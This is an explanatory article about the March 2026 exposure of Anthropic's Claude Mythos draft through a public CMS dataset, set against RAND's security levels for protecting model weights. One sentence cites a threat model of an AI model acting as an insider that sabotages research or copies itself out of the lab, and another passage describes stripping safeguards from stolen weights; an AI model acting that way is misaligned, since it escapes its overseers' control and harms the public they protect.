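# The Claude Mythos leak and security at frontier AI labs

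## What an AI lab must keep secret, and from whom

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Anthropic sells its models under the name Claude. Its most powerful line, Claude Mythos, is general-purpose and unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Anthropic (2026) announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. At first it shared the model only with partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools.

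*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) had already revealed the name Claude Mythos in March, after Anthropic left a draft of the announcement in a publicly readable data store. The leak started an argument about operational security, the everyday practices that keep an organisation's secrets and systems from people who should not have them. How much a leak matters depends on what got out and who could have obtained it, and a lab holds several very different kinds of secret.

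### What there is to steal

Security specialists categorize what an AI lab must protect in different ways. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists the models themselves, the research and software behind them, the data that goes in and the answers that come out. For the incidents of 2026, it is more useful to separate four categories: information about unreleased models; source code and research know-how; access to run a model; and model weights. A thief gains something different from each, and the lab's chances of repairing the loss also differ.

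Unreleased-model information is what a lab knows about a model it has not yet announced, including its name, abilities, risks and launch plan. A rival who reads it can time a competing launch, and an investor can trade on it, but neither can use the model itself. The lab cannot undo a leak, but it needs to keep most of this information secret only for a short time, because it intends to publish it anyway. The official announcement of Mythos came twelve days after the leak.

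Source code and know-how last longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It notes that between 2012 and 2023, these improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a lab whose know-how is two years ahead of a rival's needs about an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance. This know-how is hard to guard. Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in a conversation at a party, and others are spread across a company's code, documents and chat messages.

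Someone who steals an idea still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use it, so a training recipe is worth a great deal to a well-funded competitor and rather little to a lone hacker, who might nevertheless sell it. A lab can take leaked code offline, but it can't retrieve the copies or undo what people have learned from them. The damage shrinks when competitors discover the same trick on their own or a better one replaces it, which can take weeks or years.

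Stolen access to a model is the easiest loss for a lab to recover from. Customers' programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Someone who steals a key, or a login on a contractor's system, can use the model for as long as it works. The model stays on the lab's computers, so the lab can monitor the traffic and revoke the key.

Revoking access does not undo what a thief has already done with it, however. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. With a model like that, even an hour of unnoticed access could matter. The thief also keeps the outputs and can use them for distillation, which means training another model on them to give it some of the original's abilities. Distillation takes many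 queries, so a lab that monitors use has some chance of catching it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the lab seeing what they do with it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains how much money a thief saves by stealing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

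An adversary who has the weights can also remove the lab's restrictions on the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to anyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that have applied and passed a check. This arrangement works only while Anthropic controls the copies of the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

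No lab can recall a copied set of weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked", citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The two statements probably differ because Meta and Mistral had already given the files to people outside the company, so these were leaks by recipients rather than thefts from the labs. The defender's one advantage is size, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and moving that much data out of a building or a network is far easier to notice than an engineer remembering an idea.

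### Who might take it

Curious outsiders are the weakest attackers: hobbyists, amateur hackers, and researchers or journalists who look for unsecured files. They have little money and often no particular target. Criminals are more capable, ranging from a lone professional who tries many companies and steals whatever is easy to get, to syndicates with their own attack infrastructure and months to spend on one victim.

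Insiders are harder to rank. A disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skills but still have access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND puts insiders and syndicates in the same category because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. Insiders arguably rank higher as a threat to model weights, since they are already past many of the defences. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the lab.

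State intelligence services are the most capable attackers. RAND cites an FBI director who implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. It also cites estimates that put North Korean spending on cyber operations at around $400 million to $800 million. States can also intercept communications at the network level with legal cover, which criminals mostly can't do. And they can gain an insider by bribing or threatening an employee, or by getting their own candidate hired.

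This ranking assumes that skill is scarce, which is less true than it was. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance had produced no statistically significant improvement. So the attackers at the bottom of the ranking are probably more dangerous than descriptions from 2024 suggest. It is less clear how much AI helps with stealing weights, which requires an attacker to complete a long series of steps unnoticed.

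### RAND's five security levels

People in the field compare protections using the scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed some 30 experts, including security staff at frontier labs, and catalogued 38 ways an attacker could gain access to model weights. They sorted attacking operations into five categories by the people, time and money behind them, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also stop every attack that a lab at SL1 or SL2 would stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged in their 2026 report.

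| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access and far fewer resources |
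| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, regular software updates, and access controls on sensitive files. RAND considers it sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

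At SL2, a lab applies the industry's best security practices everywhere. It keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and has outsiders review its security. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3, the lab assumes that an attacker already has some access or ability the lab doesn't know about. It therefore lets fewer people reach the weights, and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. It also runs a programme to detect insider threats and maintains two independent layers of security in case one fails.

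The attackers at SL4 have large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that have no patch because the people who could fix them don't know about them. A lab at this level can no longer rely on software alone at the critical points and has to build protection into hardware, for example by physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. RAND calls for four independent layers of protection and warns that productivity and convenience will suffer.

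SL5 calls for eight layers of security, with the stored weights kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve it, and defined it more tentatively than the lower levels. Systems at those levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means labs must start work on buildings and hardware now.

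The scale is less precise than its numbered levels suggest. RAND presented it as a set of benchmarks and said it was neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A rating of SL2 or SL3 therefore has a more settled meaning than a rating of SL4 or SL5.

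The levels also apply only to weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for know-how and point out that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how. Neither scale covers launch plans or blog drafts.

Even so, the 2024 framework was still the standard measure in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times report of 4 December that uses RAND's levels to rate both companies at or just below level 3.

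### Misconfigurations and break-ins

A misconfiguration is a wrong or forgotten setting that leaves a system open without anyone breaking in. For example, a company may upload files to a storage service and forget to switch them from public to private, so anyone who finds the address can read them. A misconfiguration exposed the Mythos draft in March.

An attacker who breaks in has to defeat or get around some control. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) lists the usual methods in its definition of unlawful access: exploiting a vulnerability, attempting logins without authorisation, using stolen credentials, or otherwise bypassing a network's access controls. Investigators can then ask how skilled the attacker was and which defence failed. After a misconfiguration there may be no attacker to study, so the useful question is why nobody checked the setting.

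Mistakes of this sort are common. RAND found that over 11 per cent of more than 20,000 US data breaches publicly reported by government entities involved an organisation disclosing information unintentionally. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could exploit misconfigurations. RAND's SL2 measures include two basic remedies, training staff on configuration errors and monitoring settings.

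An accidental exposure can lead to a deliberate attack. In 2017 attackers seized nearly 23,000 databases that their owners had left open without a password, and demanded ransom for the data. Exposed files may also contain credentials that attackers can use to break in later. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, through an access token that granted wider permissions than intended.

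## How the Mythos draft became public in March 2026

Anthropic exposed the Mythos draft through its blog's content management system (CMS), the software that stores text, images and other files and supplies them to the site's pages. Outsiders could read unpublished material in the system without a password or an exploit. Fortune told Anthropic that the material was exposed on Thursday 26 March 2026, and ran two stories about its contents late that evening.

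### Why the store answered strangers

A content management system (CMS) holds a website's published pages and any files staff have uploaded for future pages. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic's CMS kept everything in one central store, where uploaded files were public unless someone marked them private. The store accepted requests from the internet without a login and returned files whether or not they appeared on the site, so anyone who knew how to request unpublished files could get them.

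Fortune didn't name the product, but an outside security researcher identified it in iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* as Sanity, a CMS that supplies content to websites built with other software. The addresses of images on Anthropic's site follow Sanity's pattern, and a circulating copy of the leaked page included a request in Sanity's query language. Sanity's sales page, *The Content Operating System for all your content applications*, lists Anthropic as a customer. The researcher has also found real flaws before, and iter.ca's *Security issues I've found* includes some in GitHub and GitLab, two large sites where programmers store and share code. The identification therefore looks solid, although Anthropic itself spoke only of an external tool.

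Sanity, the vendor, lets customers make a whole dataset public or private, according to its documentation, *Keeping your data safe*. Anyone can search a public dataset without logging in, which suits websites that load their text straight into the visitor's browser. Each uploaded file has a web address that opens for anyone who has it, even when the dataset is private. The address is impractical to guess because it contains a long string computed from the file's contents, and a private dataset keeps strangers from looking it up. Anthropic's dataset was public, so strangers could search it for the addresses.

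This differs slightly from Fortune's account, in which staff forgot to restrict particular files. According to Sanity's documentation, customers can restrict individual files only in a separate media library. The setting that mattered most was probably the one for the entire dataset. If so, the cause was one wrong setting rather than many separate oversights.

Anthropic had little reason to leave the dataset public. iter.ca points out that Anthropic's own servers fetch the content and assemble the pages, so visitors' browsers never contact the database. The company could presumably have blocked anonymous requests from the start without any visitor noticing.

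The Mythos page should have had another layer of protection, because Sanity hides drafts from anyone who hasn't logged in, even in a public dataset. It recognises drafts by the form of their internal names, and the leaked page's name did not have that form. Sanity was therefore probably treating the page as finished, although the text was still an editorial draft. Someone at Anthropic had apparently published it inside the CMS, or created it in a way that skipped the draft stage, before the website had any instruction to display it.

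### From discovery to closure

It is unclear how long the store was open. According to iter.ca, someone at Anthropic created and last edited the Mythos page on 13 March, so strangers could have read it for up to thirteen days before Fortune contacted the company. The older files may have been open for much longer.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, and Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, separately found the material, according to Nolan. Fortune asked Pauwels to assess it. Quartz reported instead that Fortune's reporter identified the data and that both researchers assessed it at Fortune's request. Fortune's own account is the better evidence, though it doesn't explain what led either researcher to look.

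It seems more likely that someone found the page by searching the whole store some time after 13 March. The researcher at iter.ca wondered whether someone had been watching Sanity's live feed of changes, but that person would have seen the page on 13 March and then kept it private for almost two weeks.

After Fortune told Anthropic about the problem, the company stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it. The two stories, published at 10.25 and 10.27 p.m. US Eastern time, both describe the access as already closed. Security researchers also usually tell the owner before the public, so that publicity doesn't send more people to an open system.

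The first repair seems to have been incomplete. That night the iter.ca researcher tried to fetch the Mythos page to check whether the leak was genuine, and found that the page no longer existed. But Sanity's *Data retention policy* says that the company keeps a dataset's complete history, including deleted documents, for a period that depends on the customer's plan. According to iter.ca, the default for large customers is a year. The researcher requested an earlier version of the page, and Sanity's system returned it.

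The researcher emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. The post gives no time zone, so this may have been shortly before Fortune's stories or some time after them. Anthropic replied within nine minutes and had blocked all anonymous requests by the next morning. It appears to have removed the embarrassing page first and only later changed the setting that had exposed it.

This part of the story comes from a single researcher, and it seems to conflict with Fortune's report that Anthropic had already ended public retrieval. Perhaps Anthropic closed the route that Fortune described and missed a less obvious one. Sanity's retention policy makes the researcher's account at least plausible.

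By then neither repair could make the draft secret again, because someone had put a copy online. By 27 March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) had compared two versions of the text.

### What was in the store

Pauwels counted close to 3,000 assets linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had never published on its news or research pages. The Decoder at first described them as nearly 3,000 internal documents, but an asset is any stored file, and many of these were images, banners and logos left over from earlier blog posts. The store also held PDFs and audio files. Fortune singled out only a handful of items as sensitive.

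One was an image whose title mentioned an employee's "parental leave". Fortune reports nothing else about the image, and it may have been trivial. But a personnel matter doesn't obviously belong in a store for website content, which suggests at least some staff didn't realise outsiders could read what they uploaded.

A PDF described a two-day retreat in the English countryside for the chief executives of large European companies. The venue was an 18th-century manor that is now a hotel and spa, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to attend. Guests would hear from lawmakers and policymakers about how businesses were adopting AI, and try out Claude capabilities that Anthropic had not yet released. The document didn't name the other guests. Anthropic confirmed the event and said it was part of a series it had held over the past year. This may have been the file in the store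 most immediately useful to a criminal, because details of a real invitation-only event would make a fraudulent email to an executive more convincing.

None of these accounts mentions model weights, source code, passwords or customer records among the files. Nothing in the store would have let a reader run Mythos. Apart from the retreat and the personnel item, the sensitive material was information about unreleased models.

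### What the draft said

The Mythos text was close to a finished web page, with headings and a publication date. The Decoder compared two versions that differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic was apparently still choosing between the two. The Capybara version used that name in its title and body, but its subtitle still said that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos. Both versions said the name evoked "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", an explanation that fits Mythos better than Capybara.

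The model belonged to a new tier above Opus, which had been the largest and most capable of Anthropic's three model sizes. The draft claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The press reports quote no figures.

Nolan summarised the draft as saying that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. In the passages she quotes, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that it would be followed by a wave of models that would exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The danger in the draft therefore came partly from Mythos, whose release Anthropic could control, and partly from later models, some of which other developers would presumably build.

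These claims continued an already public trend. In February, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as "high capability" for cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 came out the same week and could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software already in use. Anthropic had also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding tool, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations. A well-informed reader in March would have expected the next model to be better at hacking, but the draft added Anthropic's private view of how much better.

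The release plan followed from this view. Anthropic would first give access to a small group of organisations, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own code before attackers had a similar one. It would study the model's near-term cyber risks and share the results with defenders. It would then gradually widen access through the API, the interface that customers' programs use.

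Anthropic had cost as well as caution as a reason to go slowly. The draft called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and warned that customers would pay a great deal for it. Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. The published passages don't settle which reason mattered more, and a company with too little computing power to serve a model widely might well choose a similar launch.

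Anthropic largely followed the plan in the draft. It kept the name Mythos, and Fortune (2026) noted on 10 April that Mythos was the first model the company had publicly called too risky for public release. On 9 June, Fortune (2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5, which brought Mythos-level abilities to the general public. Anthropic said it was now more confident in its safeguards, which in most cases pass a blocked question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

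A competitor who read the draft in March would therefore have had a good outline of Anthropic's launch, but at most 25 days before the official announcement, since that is when Anthropic created the page.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic confirmed the model's existence after Fortune asked about it. A spokesperson called the model "a step change" and "the most capable we've built to date", and said that early-access customers were already testing it.

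The spokesperson told Fortune that the drafts had become readable through "an issue with one of our external CMS tools", which they attributed to "human error in the CMS configuration". The two statements differ in emphasis. Another company, Sanity, makes the tool, but the software appears to have behaved as documented, and the mistake was in how Anthropic had set it up. Sanity's design arguably contributed, because the product is open by default and every customer has to remember to restrict access.

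Anthropic also ruled out its own AI as the cause, calling the problem "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools". Fortune had good reason to ask whether AI was involved, because several technology companies had recently suffered faults from AI-written code or AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own software development with Claude. No outside evidence contradicts the denial, and people were accidentally leaving databases open long before AI tools existed.

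The spokesperson described the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication". This is a fair description of the Mythos page and the unused banners, but a poor one of the retreat document or the file about an employee's leave, which Nolan lists among the items that seemed meant to stay private or internal.

The spokesperson added that the materials "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". Outsiders can't check all of this, but what they saw is consistent with it. The CMS was an off-the-shelf product for running a website, and nobody has described a route from it to the machines that hold Claude's weights. Anonymous visitors also seem to have been able to read content but not change Anthropic's website, since Sanity requires a credential to make changes.

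### Earlier leaks of the same kind

Other technology companies, including some much larger and older than Anthropic, have made comparable mistakes. Nolan mentions two at Apple. In September 2018, hours before Apple presented its new iPhones, another site found their names in Apple's sitemap, a public file that lists a website's pages. 9to5Mac's *Apple website leak confirms all three 2018 iPhone names; 512GB storage option* (2018) explains that the names appeared in links to phone cases. Apple had updated the file for the launch slightly too early.

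Apple's other leak came in November 2025, when it launched a new web version of its App Store. It had forgotten to switch off source maps, debugging files that let a browser turn a site's compressed code back into the readable original. A visitor saved the code with a browser extension and posted it on GitHub, which had taken it down by 8 November. Mendes (2025), in *Apple accidentally leaks new web App Store front-end source code*, reports that it was the front-end code, the part that runs in the visitor's browser, and that its exposure posed no immediate security or privacy risk. Fortune less precisely describes it as the site's entire internal code. Anthropic made a more serious mistake five days after the Mythos story, when it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, judged that leak potentially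 more damaging than the draft's exposure.

Fortune briefly mentions other examples. Pre-release images and game material from Epic Games and Nintendo have leaked through staging servers, where companies prepare content before launch, and through the networks that deliver files to players. Google has left internal documentation at public addresses. Other companies' misconfigured servers have exposed data associated with Tesla vehicles.

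Apple's sitemap leak and those at the games companies had the same cause. To launch something at a set hour, a company has to load the pages and pictures in advance, often onto the same systems that serve the public. They stay secret until the announcement only if every setting on those systems is right. Anthropic's leak had the same cause but was worse than Apple's. It came almost two weeks before the launch rather than a few hours, and it revealed the company's own assessment of a dangerous product rather than a few names.

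The precedents show that such leaks are common, but they do little to excuse this one, because a company preparing a sensitive launch has every reason to check for a common error. Someone could have checked easily by requesting the unpublished page without logging in.

Such mistakes are also becoming easier to find, and Nolan argues that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, probably make the problem worse. These tools can crawl a site automatically, spot patterns in file names that a person might miss, and write scripts to search a whole data store. The 2017 ransom attacks on open databases suggest that automated scanning predates these tools, which mainly reduce the skill and patience it takes.

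The Mythos leak was a small example of this. The researcher at iter.ca had worked out which CMS Anthropic used and asked Claude to send requests to it. Claude retrieved the content behind Anthropic's website, because the database still returned content to anyone who requested it. The researcher already knew what to look for, so this is weak evidence about what a novice could do. It is also not known whether Paz or Pauwels used AI to find the files. But a company can no longer rely on an obscure address staying unnoticed for the few weeks before a launch.

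## What commentators concluded from the leak, and whether it follows

Journalists, brokers and security bloggers drew conclusions from the leak within a day. Most found it embarrassing for Anthropic, but they disagreed about what else it showed. Some took it as evidence of how Anthropic protects everything it owns, including the model. Others thought the contents of the draft mattered more than how it got out, and a few suspected that Anthropic had wanted people to find it.

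### The irony

Many writers pointed out that a company warning of unprecedented cyber risks had got a basic setting wrong. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Just Leaked Upcoming Model With "Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks"*, joked that he hoped Mythos hadn't been in charge of the blog's security. Wu Long, in *Anthropic's Mythos Leaked*, noted that Anthropic publishes safety papers, attacks its own models to find their weaknesses and campaigns for regulation, yet could not secure its blog drafts. Ng (2026), in *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*, wrote after the official launch that a model meant to improve cybersecurity had first become public through a security lapse.

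The leak is ironic, but it doesn't make Anthropic's warning false. A careless company can be right that its product is dangerous, and if so, its carelessness is another reason to worry.

*Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a 27 March note to investors from the broker XTB, offers three explanations for the leak: Anthropic can't use its own tools effectively, the tools are weaker than it claims, or it leaked the draft on purpose. The note omits a more mundane possibility, that nobody had asked the tools to check the website. Claude could probably have found the open store if asked, since the researcher at iter.ca later used it to retrieve content from there. Not asking would arguably be a failure to use the tools well, but it wouldn't be evidence of how good they are.

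Tangermann also doubted that Mythos would be the "step change" Anthropic had described, and recalled that OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen short of similar promises. This doubt was fair in March, when the only evidence was Anthropic's own word, but it looked much weaker a few weeks later. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One bug had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla then provided evidence from outside Anthropic when it used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

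Wu Long and Ng drew the more practical lesson that companies underestimate how sensitive their drafts are. Wu Long suggested that Anthropic had probably treated its CMS as a low-security system because it held "just blog drafts", although those drafts contained product strategy and security assessments. Ng recommended protecting unpublished content with the same security controls as production systems, the ones a company runs for its customers. Their lesson fits the Mythos case well, since Anthropic kept a candid risk assessment in the same store as old banners. Ng's recommendation may be stricter than necessary, because a company could instead keep its few sensitive drafts out of the website's store until launch day.

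### From the blog to the weights

A more serious argument is that a company careless with its website may also be careless with its models. In March, commentators mostly made this point about security culture in general and didn't mention model weights. Wu Long wrote of a gap between Anthropic's stated values and its practice, and added that a team's security is only as strong as its most overlooked system. A later newsletter post, *Own Your AI (Or Someone Else Does)*, lists the CMS leak among several lapses and concludes more bluntly that nobody should trust a company with their data if it can't protect its own model, which the post calls its "crown jewel".

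Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, used the leak in a political fight. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After Fortune's stories, Michael asked online whether it was now clear that "we have a problem here". Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents 'Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,' Much to Pentagon's Pleasure* questions his sincerity, because he has financial ties to Anthropic's competitors and the Pentagon had been demanding more use of Claude. Neither point shows he was wrong. Gizmodo's better objection is that most military uses of Claude run, or are supposed to run, inside separate secure environments, which a setting on the company's blog doesn't affect.

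The same objection applies to Wu Long's remark about the most overlooked system. A weak system endangers the others only if an attacker can get from one to the next. No such route from the blog store to the weights is known, so the lapse matters mainly because it might reveal habits that affect both systems, such as failing to keep a list of everything exposed to the internet or accepting a vendor's default settings without checking them.

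People made stronger versions of the argument in late April, after outsiders used Mythos with the help of a contractor's access. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies didn't have access too. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached it. These inferences start from a failure that let outsiders use the model, not just read a blog draft. But Lindner was reasoning from what amateurs had managed, and cited no direct evidence of Chinese access. Even if he was right, using a model through someone's account is different from having a copy of its weights.

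### Why a website may be a poor guide

Anthropic told Nolan that the leak did not involve its core infrastructure, which partly answers the commentators. A fuller answer would be that a communications or web team usually runs a company's blog, with tools built for publishing, while infrastructure and security engineers protect the model weights, with tools built to restrict access. The two groups have different skills and managers, so a mistake by one is weak evidence about the other.

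A sensible company also spends its security budget where a loss would do the most harm. The Mythos draft had to stay secret only until the launch, while the weights have to stay secret for as long as the model is dangerous. If Anthropic guarded its blog drafts as strictly as its weights, it would probably waste effort that could go into protecting the weights.

This argument is good but has some gaps. Anthropic hasn't said which team configured the CMS or whether its security staff had ever reviewed it, so the separation is only a plausible assumption. Some protections are also supposed to cover the whole company, such as the staff training and monitoring of settings that RAND recommends at SL2. A company that did both everywhere should have noticed that strangers could search its unpublished files. The same executives also presumably set deadlines and budgets for both teams, so pressure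 from them to launch too fast could affect both.

The draft's content also weakens the reply. A writer in communications couldn't have known on their own how Mythos compared with other models at hacking. Someone closer to the research must have passed that assessment on, so at least one piece of sensitive information had already moved from the well-guarded side of the company to the badly guarded one. But weights are much harder to pass along by accident, because they are so large and nobody needs them to write a blog post.

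### How much the leak should change an estimate

Both sides could agree on every fact about the leak and still disagree about how strongly the two kinds of failure are correlated. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much their conclusions depend on this correlation. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of Anthropic's security.

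Suppose that before the leak you thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic's controls on its weights were poor. Then among 100 labs that look just like it from outside, you would expect 30 to have poor weight controls and 70 to have sound ones. Suppose also that, over some period, 60 per cent of labs with poor controls and 40 per cent of labs with sound controls have an embarrassing public lapse. That gives 18 labs with poor controls and 28 with sound ones. If all you learn about a lab is that it had a lapse, the chance that its weight controls are poor is 18 out of 46, or 39 per cent.

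Now suppose that labs with sound weight controls are careful about everything, and have only a 10 per cent chance of a public lapse. The same 18 labs with poor controls have a lapse, but only 7 with sound controls do. The chance that a lab with a lapse has poor weight controls is then 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent.

The calculation is simpler in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

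odds after the lapse = odds before × (chance of a lapse at a poor lab ÷ chance of a lapse at a sound lab)

The fraction in brackets is 1.5 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the reply is completely right and website lapses have nothing to do with weight controls, it is 1, and the estimate stays at 30 per cent. The result also depends heavily on what you believed beforehand:

| Chance of poor weight controls before the leak | After it, if lapse rates are 60% (poor) and 40% (sound) | After it, if lapse rates are 60% (poor) and 10% (sound) |
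|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |
| 60% | 69% | 90% |

Someone like Michael, who already distrusted Anthropic, and a reader who had admired its security could both reason correctly from the leak and still disagree widely about the company.

The true ratio seems more likely to be near 1.5 than near 6, because this kind of mistake is so common. Apple and Google have accidentally exposed unreleased or internal material, and OpenAI apparently has too. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* describes an internal menu for choosing models that accidentally went live. It revealed several unreleased names, including GPT-5.5, and some developers tested the model before they lost access. The site is a weak source, but the incident is ordinary. If well-run companies often make this mistake, it is only weak evidence about how well a company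 is run.

However, these precedents are less decisive than they look. Outsiders don't know whether Apple, Google or OpenAI guard their most valuable secrets well, so they can't assume these are companies with good security that had a lapse. A list of leaks also leaves out the companies that launched products for years without one. And the Mythos leak was worse than most of the precedents, because it exposed a company's private view of how dangerous its product was. A lab with good security is less likely to make a mistake that bad than to leak a product name, but so is a lab with poor security, so it is unclear whether the worse leak is stronger evidence of poor security.

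### What would settle the question

The most useful general evidence would be a comparison of many companies, showing whether those that leave websites and storage open also suffer more thefts from their best-protected systems. Cyber insurers might have the records for this. Few companies hold anything comparable to frontier model weights, so even a clear result would apply only partly to AI labs.

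Anthropic could also say much more about its own case. VPNCentral's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos leak reveals a stronger AI model* noted soon after the leak that the company had published no full timeline or inventory of the exposed files, and had not said whether anyone besides journalists had read them. An explanation of why the setting was wrong would matter most. If the security team had never heard of the CMS, the problem might be confined to tools that other departments buy for themselves. If the team had reviewed the setup and missed the open dataset, or had reported it and been ignored, there would be more reason to worry about the systems the team guards.

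Anthropic's response is also evidence, but it is mixed. Its quick reply to the iter.ca researcher suggests someone was watching for such reports, but its first fix seems to have been incomplete.

Further lapses would also count, especially in other parts of the company. After the Claude Code leak, Roy Paz, one of the researchers who had found the Mythos draft, told Nolan that the company seemed to lack the multiple checks usual at large firms. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its normal release safeguards. A mistake in releasing software is harder to blame on a web team. Still, two lapses in one week might share a cause, such as a rushed launch, in which case the second would add less evidence than the first.

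All of this evidence is indirect. If a competent outside team tried to copy the weights and published the result, nobody would need to rely on the blog leak to judge how well the weights are protected.

### What rivals, attackers and investors could learn

Some commentators cared more about who could use the information than about Anthropic's carelessness. Ng called the material "competitive intelligence", and the draft did give competitors an outline of Anthropic's launch.

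A rival probably could not have done much with the leaked information in the twelve days before the announcement. Training a frontier model takes months, so a competitor could at most have changed its own launch date, prices or publicity. OpenAI already had a strong model, which it called Spud, on the way. Higgins (2026), in the trade publication IT Brew, cites reports that Spud would rival Mythos and that other large companies would soon have similar models. There is no public evidence that a competitor changed its plans because of the leak.

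Attackers learned even less that was useful to them. Gold and Lyngaas point out in *Anthropic's next model could be a 'watershed moment' for cybersecurity* that OpenAI had warned in December that its upcoming models posed a "high" cybersecurity risk. The danger was already public, and the draft contained no exploit. The leak might still have given some attackers a reason to hurry, because a group saving zero-days for later could infer that defenders would soon have a much better tool for finding those vulnerabilities.

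According to Nolan's article of 7 April, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by between 5 and 11 per cent immediately after Fortune's report. Investors feared that increasingly capable AI models would reduce demand for their products.

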